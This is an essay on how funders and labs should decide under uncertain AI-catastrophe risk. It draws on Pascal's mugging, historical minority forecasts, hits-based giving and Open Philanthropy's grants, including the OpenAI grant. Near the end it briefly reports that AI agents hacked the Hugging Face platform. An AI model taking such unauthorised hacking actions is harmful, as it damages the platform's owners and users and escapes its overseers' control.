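Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, starts with many sets of assumptions. Analysts look for an option that does reasonably well under most of them, then examine the conditions in which it would fail. If the chance of danger is anywhere from 1% to 20%, testing is at most $13 billion worse on average than the best option, while allowing the release can be $120 billion worse and a ban can be $190 billion worse. Testing is therefore the robust choice, and people who disagree about the probability could accept it for different reasons.

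Someone still has to choose the range of probabilities. If sceptics persuade the analysts to use 0.1% to 2%, allowing the release is best across the whole range. The result also depends on how much harm testing would prevent. If it would prevent only 1%, it would save at most $10 billion, so it wouldn't justify its $20 billion cost even if the model were certain to be dangerous. The analysts should therefore vary the share of harm prevented (r) as widely as the probability of danger (p).

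### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

As the possible loss L grows, the action threshold approaches zero, so even an absurd threat can seem worth acting on if its probability is above zero and L is large enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you pay him. Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which the mugger promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal a reward for handing over his wallet. Whenever Pascal doubts the offer, the mugger can promise more, until the tiny chance of a vast reward seems worth more than the wallet.

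The forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that people can defeat a mugger's threat by committing in advance to ignore all blackmail, but this doesn't help when the mugger promises a reward instead. One reply is that keeping the wallet also has a tiny chance of leading to a vast reward, so Pascal has no reason to favour the chance the mugger mentions. Another is that the mugger is less likely to keep a bigger promise. If the probability that he delivers falls at least as fast as the reward grows, he gains nothing by promising more. Shrinking Pascal's estimate of the reward toward his prior gives a similar result, because the estimate is almost all noise.

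A lab or funder that puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% is acting on a much higher probability than Pascal faces with the mugger. People routinely insure their homes against fires that are much less likely than that. The lab or funder can also revise its estimate in light of evidence such as test results and near misses, while Pascal has only the mugger's word. And the loss doesn't have to be astronomical to justify acting on a 10% risk. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that, by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without appealing to the vast number of people who might live in the far future.

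Even sceptics may have reason to fund work on reducing the risk. At $10 million a life, the deaths of about 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. A $1 billion programme that removed 1% of the risk that everyone dies would therefore be worth funding if that risk were above about 0.003%. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%, and its concerned group put it at 20%. If those were chances that everyone dies, both groups should want the programme. If the programme removed only 0.01% of the risk, the threshold would be about 0.3%, and only the concerned group should want it. A sceptic can therefore oppose the programme by arguing that the risk is very low or that the money would achieve little, but she can't dismiss a 10% estimate just by calling it a Pascal's mugging.

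The comparison with a mugging is stronger when r is tiny. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the story to a pub, where a stranger asks for a pint because buying it has a minute chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. A donor who gives $10,000 to AI safety may be in a similar position. If her gift reduces the chance of extinction by one in ten billion, it saves 0.8 of the 8 billion people alive on average, but it will almost certainly make no difference.

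The EA Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* compares AI safety work to voting, which most people don't regard as a mugging. One vote almost never decides an election, but millions of votes together do. The comparison is fair if AI safety donors and researchers together have a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe. If all their work combined had only a one-in-a-billion chance of helping, each donor would be much closer to Pascal's position, even if a catastrophe were likely.

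## What happened when people acted on minority estimates in other fields?

People in other fields have often acted on estimates that most experts rejected, and in many cases we now know the outcome. Some were right years before almost everyone else, some raised expensive false alarms, and the physicist Leo Szilard did both.

### The atomic bomb

In September 1933 Szilard realised that a chain reaction might release the energy inside atoms. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, had just dismissed hopes of atomic power as "moonshine". Szilard reasoned that if a neutron struck an atom that then gave off two neutrons, each could strike another atom, and the reaction would double at every step. He kept the idea secret because it could lead to weapons, as Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

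Szilard spent years looking for an element that could sustain a chain reaction. In December 1938 he gave up and told the British Admiralty that it no longer needed to keep his patent secret. That same month the chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons can split uranium, and Szilard soon withdrew his letter. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, still called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said 10%, and Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it.

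Many physicists thought that a bomb would need tonnes of uranium. In 1940, Frisch and Peierls pointed out that earlier arguments had overlooked pure uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium (*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*). Peierls had published the theory a few months earlier without putting any numbers into it (American Nuclear Society, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). When the two men did the calculation, they found that about one pound would be enough (Linda Hall Library, *Rudolf Peierls*). The true figure is roughly a hundred times larger, but *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges their analysis "fundamentally sound". Their main conclusion still held because an aircraft could carry a bomb of the right size.

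Governments were slow to act. Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt in August 1939, but the United States spent only $15 million on the bomb over the next three years. When Britain sent a report on its more advanced work, the head of the American programme filed it without showing it to his scientists. Once the US government committed itself, it spent about $1.8 billion, equal to nine days of its war spending. The bombs worked, and in August 1945 they killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

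Szilard and his colleagues were wrong, though, to think they were in a race with Germany. The fear was reasonable in 1939, when the German war office started a secret nuclear project, but Germany decided against a large bomb programme in 1942, according to *Are you really in a race?*. Its scientists had measured graphite wrongly and ruled it out for reactors, and they seem never to have considered the kind of bomb that Frisch and Peierls described. Szilard's caution may have helped, because he had persuaded Fermi not to publish results that would have exposed the graphite error.

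Ord is surprised that Britain and the United States spied so little on the German bomb programme, since fear of it was a main reason for their own. Allied investigators found convincing evidence in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, but the American project continued. The people who had correctly believed a bomb was possible, when most experts doubted it, were therefore wrong about a German programme they could have investigated much earlier.

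### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light.

A year earlier James Lovelock, who had first measured CFCs across the Atlantic, had written that they posed no conceivable hazard. The chairman of DuPont, the largest manufacturer, called the new theory rubbish. But Molina and Rowland weren't in the minority for long. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences largely accepted their chemistry and estimated that continued use would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer, with a plausible range of 2% to 20%.

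The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s, before anyone had measured ozone loss that they could attribute to CFCs. The restrictions cost little because manufacturers could switch to cheaper propellants. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators would have been much harder, and governments mostly postponed it.

The Academy's estimate rose to more than 15% in 1979 and fell to between 2% and 4% by 1984, so a government that followed the latest figure would have changed its mind twice. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine would destroy ozone, but their model didn't include the reactions on icy clouds that caused this loss. The early restrictions were an inexpensive precaution against damage that turned out to be faster and more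 concentrated than anyone had expected.

### Bets against American mortgages

Michael Burry, who ran the small hedge fund Scion Capital, read the documents behind American mortgage bonds and concluded that many of the bonds would fail. Many borrowers had loans whose low interest rates would jump after two years. After that, they could afford their mortgages only by refinancing, which would be difficult if house prices stopped rising.

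Rating agencies gave most of these bonds their highest grade. In 2005 Ben Bernanke, who would soon head the US central bank, thought a national fall in house prices unlikely because the country had never had one. That was roughly true of the decades since the Second World War, but lenders had not made loans like these on such a scale before.

From May 2005 Burry bought contracts that would pay out if particular mortgage bonds failed. They cost roughly 2% of the insured amount each year. Assuming he held a contract for three years and it paid in full when the bond failed, it was worth buying if the chance of failure was above about 6%. Buying would have made sense even if he had been much less confident than he was.

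He did need to keep paying until he was proved right. In 2006 his fund lost about 18% while American share prices rose, and many of his clients wanted their money back. He stopped them from withdrawing the money tied up in the bet, and some threatened to sue. If he had let them leave, he would have had to sell many of the contracts before they paid off. The bonds collapsed in 2007, and Burry made his investors more than $700 million. John Paulson, who made a similar bet with a larger fund, earned about $15 billion that year. An investor with the same estimate but less patient clients could easily have gone out of business in 2006, and few people would have heard of her.

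### Team B and the Soviet threat

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let outside critics review the secret evidence that the agency's analysts used to assess Soviet forces. The historian Richard Pipes led the best-known group, Team B, which concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Its members relied heavily on Soviet military writings and distrusted the CIA's analysts, who had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s.

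The analysts also expected Soviet forces to grow, but they were less sure what Soviet leaders intended. After the review, the official estimate became more pessimistic. Several members of Team B later campaigned for more military spending, and some joined the Reagan administration, which increased that spending sharply. Historians disagree about how much of the increase the review caused, so the cost of the mistake is unknown.

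Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had fewer than half that many. The group also found no sign that Soviet forces had a new way to detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. By that reasoning, almost no evidence could have reassured the group. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had grown much more slowly since 1976 than the agency had thought. A later internal review found that the agency's own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how fast Soviet forces were modernising.

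The consensus estimate was therefore too low in the 1960s and too high afterwards, and Team B moved it further from the truth.

### Famine forecasts and a bet on metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He reasoned that population was growing faster than food production could. He was less isolated than Szilard had been, because many experts also feared famine, but few expected it on that scale.

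Fear of overpopulation influenced governments and the organisations that lent to them. In 1976 India sterilised more than six million men, many of them under pressure or by force. Such fears were widespread before Ehrlich wrote, so it is unclear how much difference his book made. Famines killed a few million people during the 1970s, and food production per person rose. Bad luck doesn't explain all of Ehrlich's error, because Indian and Pakistani farmers had begun planting new varieties of wheat before the book came out, and India harvested a record crop the year it was published.

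Luck mattered more in Ehrlich's bet with the economist Julian Simon, who thought that human ingenuity would make resources cheaper. In 1980 Simon let Ehrlich choose any raw materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bet that the same amounts would cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation. They cost less than half as much, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

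*The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that economists later checked every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 62% of the time. Those periods overlap, so they amount to only about ten separate decades. But they suggest that Simon could easily have lost, and that metal prices over one decade are a poor test of how population growth affects human welfare. Observers could therefore learn very little from the bet about who was right, even though both men had agreed to a clear test and staked money on it.

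### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

In early 1976 doctors found swine flu in 13 soldiers at Fort Dix, an American army base, one of whom died. Tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it. Scientists linked a similar virus to the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. They feared a repeat because few people under 50 had any immunity to the virus.

President Ford accepted a recommendation that almost all the experts appeared to support, although they disagreed a great deal in private. Neustadt and Fineberg report in *The Swine Flu Affair* that most members of the government's vaccine committee privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. That is a twelvefold difference in odds, but nobody argued about it at their meeting on 10 March. One prominent flu specialist, Edwin Kilbourne, thought a pandemic very likely.

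The estimates became more alarming as they moved up the government. David Sencer, who led the Center for Disease Control, wrote of a "strong possibility" in his memo. The health secretary then told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". When Ford met a group of scientists on 24 March and asked for a show of hands, everyone supported the plan. No one objected when he asked for objections, though one scientist later regretted staying silent.

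Congress approved $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* puts the cost of the 1957 flu pandemic to the United States at about $7 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of a loss that size, the programme was worth its price as long as the probability of such a pandemic was above about 4%. By that calculation, an adviser should have objected if they thought the probability was 2%, but not if they thought it was 20%. Someone who feared a pandemic as severe as the one in 1918 could have justified the programme at a much lower probability.

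Russell Alexander, a member of the committee, asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to people, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling because a shot takes two weeks to work and air travel could spread the virus faster than that. Stockpiling wouldn't have saved much money, since the vaccine was $100 million of the planned $134 million, but it would have spared healthy people the side effects of a vaccine they might never need.

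Vaccination began on 1 October. No one had found another outbreak by then, and the pandemic never came. More than 40 million people had received a shot by 16 December, when officials suspended the programme to investigate cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and sometimes death. Later studies found about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

That doesn't prove that buying the vaccine was a mistake, since most of the advisers had always thought a pandemic unlikely. The more serious mistake was treating production and vaccination as one decision. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that only production faced an urgent deadline, because manufacturers had to order eggs. They suggest the government could have made vaccination depend on a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer pointed out that officials did review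 the programme in June, July and December. But they had never written down which assumptions the plan depended on, so for months they didn't count the lack of new cases as a reason to stop.

### Hindsight and forgotten dissenters

Knowing how these decisions turned out makes them hard to judge fairly. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each possible ending had been. People who hadn't been told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance. Those told that the British had won gave it 57%, even though he asked them to judge from the facts in the account. Similarly, readers who know about the 2008 financial crisis probably exaggerate how obvious it was in 2005 that a crisis was coming.

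People also tend to check who predicted a disaster only after it has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that this makes it worthwhile to always predict disaster. Suppose disaster follows 5 of 100 warning signs. One forecaster gives it a 90% chance every time, and another gives it 5%. If we check only the five disasters, the first forecaster's Brier score is 0.01 and the second's is 0.90, so the first seems far better (lower is better). Over all 100 cases, the first scores 0.77 and the second 0.05. Forecasters who know they will be judged only after disasters have a reason to exaggerate, according to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023).

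A long run of correct predictions may be luck if enough people are making predictions. Gardner notes in *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus*, an article about an octopus that became famous for predicting football results, that the chance of calling eight coin flips correctly is 1 in 256. Among thousands of guessers, a few will have perfect records, and we mostly hear about those few (survivorship bias), as with the funds that bet on AI.

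Collections of past warnings have a similar problem. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies on early warnings contained only dangers that governments had ignored. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions and received none that they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner later examined 88 alleged false alarms and found that only four really were false alarms, including swine flu. They counted a case only if a government had imposed rules and scientists had since become confident that the danger wasn't real. About a third of the 88 were still unresolved, and others were excluded because no regulator had acted. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their study does show that critics of regulation often choose bad examples, but it doesn't show what share of all warnings are false, because nobody has a list of all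 warnings.

### When a correct prediction is a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a famous success may even be evidence that a forecaster has poor judgment. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasts. Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who consider all the available information seldom predict them. Forecasters who overreact to signals predict extreme outcomes more often, so they also make more of the correct predictions of such outcomes (NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*).

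Suppose inflation varies around its usual rate with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Two forecasters see the same signal about next year's rate, and the signal's error has the same standard deviation. The best forecast under the shrinkage formula is halfway between the usual rate and the signal. The careful forecaster makes that forecast, while the other believes the signal completely. The table shows how well each predicts inflation more than two points above the usual rate, which happens about 2% of the time.

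| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inflation surges she predicts | 6% | 63% |
| Share of her surge predictions that come true | 60% | 18% |
| Average squared error of all her forecasts | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The overreacting forecaster correctly predicts ten times as many surges, although she has no better information and her forecasts are worse overall. If the two types are equally common, and we know only that someone correctly predicted a surge, the odds are about 10 to 1 that she overreacts. A second correct prediction would raise those odds further.

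In the laboratory experiments, people whose wild bets succeeded were on average the worst predictors. The professional data came from a *Wall Street Journal* survey of about 50 economists between July 2002 and July 2005. A forecast counted as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast, according to Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, as Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*.

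Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, visited a company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He decided that people had plenty of money and raised his inflation forecast. He was right and came first in the survey, but he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

A post on the investment blog Daily Speculations objects that three years of data are too few and that the study's measure of success biases the result. The first objection is serious, because bold forecasts do badly in calm years and pessimists might have done better in a sample that included 2008. Even then, one great success would not reliably predict a forecaster's later accuracy. In 2006 Nouriel Roubini warned of a housing crash and recession, but in March 2009 he predicted that the S&P 500 would fall below 600 that year. It ended the year above 1,100. One of Paulson's main funds lost about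 half its value in 2011. Success may also make people reckless. Chicago Booth describes experiments in which people who had guessed random events correctly tended to credit their skill and take bigger risks afterwards.

The model doesn't justify ignoring everyone who has made a surprising correct prediction, because in the example both forecasters see the same signal. Burry had read loan documents that most investors hadn't, so his success is better evidence of skill than Sohn's. Before deciding whether to act on a forecaster's next alarm, we should also ask how often her alarms are false. If 18% of them come true and the action threshold is 5%, the next one is worth acting on, even though it is probably false.

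### What separates the cases

Szilard, Molina and Rowland, and Burry each described a mechanism whose parts other people could check before the main event. Physicists could measure how many neutrons uranium releases, chemists could test how chlorine reacts with ozone, and investors could look up the date when a borrower's payments would rise. Team B's claim was mostly about what Soviet leaders wanted, which outsiders couldn't measure. Ehrlich also had a mechanism, but it depended on farmers failing to improve their harvests, and the early evidence was already against him.

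Cheap early tests also helped. The United States had spent less than 1% of the atomic bomb's eventual cost when it committed to building it. A cheap test can limit the damage if a dissenter is wrong, though it doesn't make her more likely to be right. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, and within months many laboratories had tried and failed to repeat it. Tests are useful only if people act on the results. In 1976 the search for more swine flu cases was a good test, but the vaccinations went ahead even though it had found nothing for months.

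A dissenter's willingness to stop may be the most useful sign, because outsiders can look for it before they know who is right. Szilard gave up his patent when his experiments failed. Ehrlich, by contrast, wrote in 2009 that his book had been much too optimistic. Most of the people who built the atomic bomb also kept going after they learned that Germany had no bomb, so even people who were right about the technology found it hard to stop once they had momentum and a budget.

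Six famous cases are too few to establish any of this. Suppose three count as successes and three as failures. A yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to success, and equally likely to be present or absent in each case, would separate the two groups perfectly 1 time in 32. Someone who considered 20 such features would have a 47% chance of finding at least one that did. The features above don't separate the cases perfectly, and other cases don't fit the pattern. For example, Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents drift, and geologists rejected the idea for decades, partly because he had no convincing mechanism, but he was right that continents move.

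Better evidence would come from a list of dissenting estimates compiled before the outcomes were known, including those later forgotten. Researchers could record whether each dissenter had a checkable mechanism, a stated reason to stop, and a test that took little time or money, then check who was right.

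## When should a funder back a view that most experts reject?

A view that most experts reject is probably wrong, but a grant to support it may still be one of a funder's best. Few other people will be working on it, so each dollar can achieve more if the view is right.

Suppose one approach to preventing an AI catastrophe has a 50% chance of being sound and receives $500 million a year, while another has a 5% chance and receives $5 million. If both are sound, and each doubling of a sound approach's budget does the same amount of good, an extra dollar does 100 times as much good when given to the second. The second is only a tenth as likely to be sound, so on average the extra dollar does ten times as much good there.

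The 5% should be the funder's all-things-considered estimate, which includes the experts' disagreement. Defying a consensus may lower the chance of success by more than it raises the value of success. For example, a new way of landing a plane that 99.9% of pilots reject as dangerous wouldn't be ten times as useful, if it worked, as one that 99% reject. The funder therefore shouldn't ignore the consensus, though some people argue that the two effects are similar in size and cancel out.

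Other funders may have rejected an idea for good reasons, and a funder that searches for neglected ideas will tend to pick ones it has overrated (the optimizer's curse). Cari Tuna, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that a problem may be neglected because it is hard to make progress on. When a grant is uncertain, she looks for people with the right expertise and for signs that partial progress is possible.

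### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Open Philanthropy argued for what it calls hits-based giving, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths does as much good, on average, as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. If the risky grant could prevent 10,000 deaths, a funder that made ten such grants would expect nine to fail, but would still expect to prevent twice as many deaths as with ten safe grants.

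If the ten grants are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 35%. With 30 grants, that chance falls to 4%. But grants that all depend on one claim, such as that AI will transform the world before 2036, could fail together no matter how many there are.

A funder also learns little from a run of failures. If each grant had only a 3% chance of success, the ten would prevent 3,000 deaths on average, fewer than the safe grants. Yet all ten would fail 74% of the time, only about twice as often as if each had a 10% chance. A funder could therefore waste money for years before it had good evidence of its mistake.

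Open Philanthropy gave three reasons to expect the best grants to be risky. First, a few risky grants have had huge effects. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research that led to the new wheat varieties Ehrlich failed to account for in his famine forecast, and Katharine McCormick funded crucial early work on the contraceptive pill when governments would not. We can't infer from famous successes like these how often such grants fail. Second, philanthropists don't need to make a profit or win votes, so they can support work that companies and governments avoid. Third, venture capitalists also make their money from a few big successes among risky investments. But they usually find out when a company has failed, while a philanthropist may never learn whether a grant prevented anything.

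The approach has limits. Open Philanthropy thought it a bad sign if no expert agreed with it, and hoped to take sides in disputes between experts after studying them closely. It said a funder should be open about its doubts, look for the best objections and never deceive or coerce people. It also considered how much damage a misguided project could do. In the example, if each of the nine failures caused 600 deaths, the ten risky grants would save a net 4,600 lives, fewer than the safe grants would.

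### How scientists should divide their work

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher showed that a scientific community can gain when some members pursue a theory that all of them think is probably false. Suppose 100 scientists agree that theory A has an 80% chance of being true and theory B has a 20% chance. If *n* of them work on the true theory, their chance of solving the problem is n / (n + 20), so the first few scientists raise that chance much more than the last few.

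| Scientists on A | Scientists on B | Chance that someone solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 67% |
| 92 | 8 | 71% |
| 73 | 27 | 74% |
| 50 | 50 | 71% |

The best split has 27 people working on theory B, although none of them has to believe it. If everyone worked on the more likely theory, nobody would choose B. Kitcher pointed out that the desire for credit can help. If those who solve the problem share the credit equally, scientists who care only about credit will split 92 to 8, because the few who work on B would each get a larger share if it succeeded. That is better than no split, but still leaves too few people on B. A funder could improve the split by paying 19 more scientists to work on B, even if the funder agrees with everyone else that B is probably wrong.

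The philosopher Kevin Zollman later found that communication can reduce this useful variety. He simulated scientists who choose between two methods and learn from their own results and those of their contacts. When everyone saw everyone else's results, the group reached agreement faster but was more likely to settle on the worse method.

Suppose an old treatment works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time. A trial of the new treatment on ten patients will have three or fewer successes about 5% of the time. If every laboratory sees that trial first and gives up, no one will discover the mistake. If five laboratories each run a trial before hearing from the others, all five are extremely unlikely to get a result this bad. Zollman thought something similar had happened with stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers rejected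 the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that they usually do.

In later simulations, limiting communication helped mainly when the better method was hard to identify, as it surely is for preventing an AI catastrophe. Zollman also found that scientists with stubborn opinions can preserve a variety of approaches even if everyone shares results. But a community that is both stubborn and poorly connected may take far too long to agree, so dissenters are most useful if evidence can eventually change their minds.

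### A field with one main funder

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, provides much of the world's philanthropic money for AI safety. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s best guess is that it gave $400 million in 2025, about 70% of the listed total, and that the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. For 2026, the bulletin forecasts $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Coefficient Giving's share should therefore fall to a little over half.

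When a field has many funders, each can back its favourite approach and leave the others to balance it. A dominant funder has to do the balancing itself, because the approaches it rejects may get almost nothing. If each funder wrongly rejects 70% of good but unusual ideas, a single funder leaves 70% of them with no money, while ten funders deciding independently leave only 3%. But a dominant funder has an advantage when a project could do serious damage, because ten independent funders give a bad idea ten chances to find money, which is the unilateralist's curse again.

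Hits-based giving makes this problem worse. Open Philanthropy wanted the person who knew most about a cause to choose the grants for that cause, because committees tend to pick projects that nobody objects to. This is sensible for one funder among many, but when a field has one main funder, it can leave nearly everyone dependent on one person's taste. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warns against the related mistake of a funder thinking it has all the answers and treating the groups it supports almost like subcontractors.

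A dominant funder could give part of its budget to people who can choose grants without its approval. It could also take applications from anyone. When EA Funds, which makes smaller grants, launched its Transformative AI Fund, it argued that funders who start from their own view of what should exist miss projects they never thought to ask for.

### How much to stake

Suppose an investor can pay 5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AI passes some milestone. The price implies a 5% chance, but she believes 30%. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs (not the philosopher who wrote about peer disagreement), worked out what share of her money a gambler should stake on each bet to make it grow as fast as possible over many bets. For a contract like this one, the rule is:

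stake = (p − m) / (1 − m)

Suppose a funder's probability is p = 30% and the market price is m = 5%. She should stake (p − m)/(1 − m) = 0.25/0.95 of her money, or about 26%. If she first pools her estimate with the market's by taking the geometric mean of the two odds, her estimate falls to about 13% and her stake to about 8.5%.

The table shows how fast her money would typically grow over many such bets with each stake.

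| True chance | Growth per bet if she stakes 26% | Growth per bet if she stakes 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +38% | +25% |
| 13% | −3% | +5% |
| 5% | −18% | −4% |

If the true chance is 13%, the contract is worth more than twice its price. But an investor who stakes 26% of her money each time will still gradually lose it, because her wins are too rare to make up for her large losses. A smaller stake makes her money grow more slowly if her estimate was right, but it protects her if she was only partly right.

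The Kelly rule assumes that the investor can reinvest her winnings. A donor whose grant saves 10,000 lives gets no money back, so she has no reason to size her grants to maximise the growth of her fund. She should keep adding to a grant until the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. If each doubling of a successful grant adds the same amount of good, she should spend in proportion to its chance of success. Lowering her estimate of that chance from 30% to 13% would then cut the grant by 56%, while the Kelly rule would cut the investor's stake by 68%. If the last dollar did as much good as the first, the donor should spend her whole budget on the grant with the highest expected value, even if it would probably fail.

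Few donors are in exactly that position. A funder known for its successes can attract money from others, and Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than its main backers. A spectacular failure could drive such donors away, so a funder that has them has a reason to be more careful than one that spends only its own money.

### Open Philanthropy's bet on AI

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when it helped pay for a research programme funded mostly by Elon Musk. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more (Karnofsky 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was only fairly confident that a thorough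 investigation would support 10%, but highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

Experts hadn't clearly rejected this estimate. In the survey Karnofsky considered most useful, the median answer from leading researchers was a 10% chance that by 2024 AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. But he thought most of them had answered off the cuff, and he relied more on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, researchers who were close friends of his.

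In a second post that spring, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky worried that his advisers and the effective altruism movement formed an "echo chamber". His team asked 35 other researchers to talk, making a particular effort to reach sceptics, and spoke to 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined. Most of the 25 had spent little time on the risks of AI. Open Philanthropy therefore disagreed less with experts' conclusions than with how little anyone was doing about the risks.

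Karnofsky's case also didn't require a catastrophe to be likely. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not highly probable overall, but that the stakes might make the risk very important anyway. He expected AI to be good for the world on the whole, and thought most regulation at the time would be unhelpful.

The early grants were small compared with today's. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS has grown from five fellows in its first group to about 100 at a time, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

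In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen write that the 10% estimate felt very bold in 2016 but that their early views now seem accurate or even conservative. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, at first doubted that AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought. He later told Semafor that the early bets had "aged really well" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Two months before the interview, AI agents had hacked the developer platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped to start, to analyse the attack.

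The journalist Dylan Matthews, an early critic, agrees with him. Matthews attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 and wrote that speculation about AI might distract the movement from helping poor people and animals. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he says it is now extremely obvious that he was wrong. He had assumed that mainstream computer scientists and insurers would be preparing for AI if it were so important. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his original article shows that he did change his mind.

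The bet depended on two claims, that AI would soon matter enormously and that grants could make it safer. The evidence for the first claim is strong. In an EA Forum discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one reader said there was no strong evidence for the second, and asked whether work on the character of Anthropic's Claude had done more than put a "nice and brittle mask" on it. Training hundreds of researchers is an achievement, but it doesn't show how much risk they have removed. A funder can be right about p, the probability of a danger, and still be wrong about r, the share of that danger its grants can prevent.

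### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's most disputed grant gave OpenAI $30 million over three years from March 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its safety work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the money mattered less than the partnership. If transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over it than groups that worked only on safety.

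Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined, and argued that OpenAI mainly gained a respected funder's endorsement.

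Critics now argue that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI helped a company that sped up AI and left less time to make it safe. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. The commenter thought OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit arm a little sooner, or its first donors would have given more.

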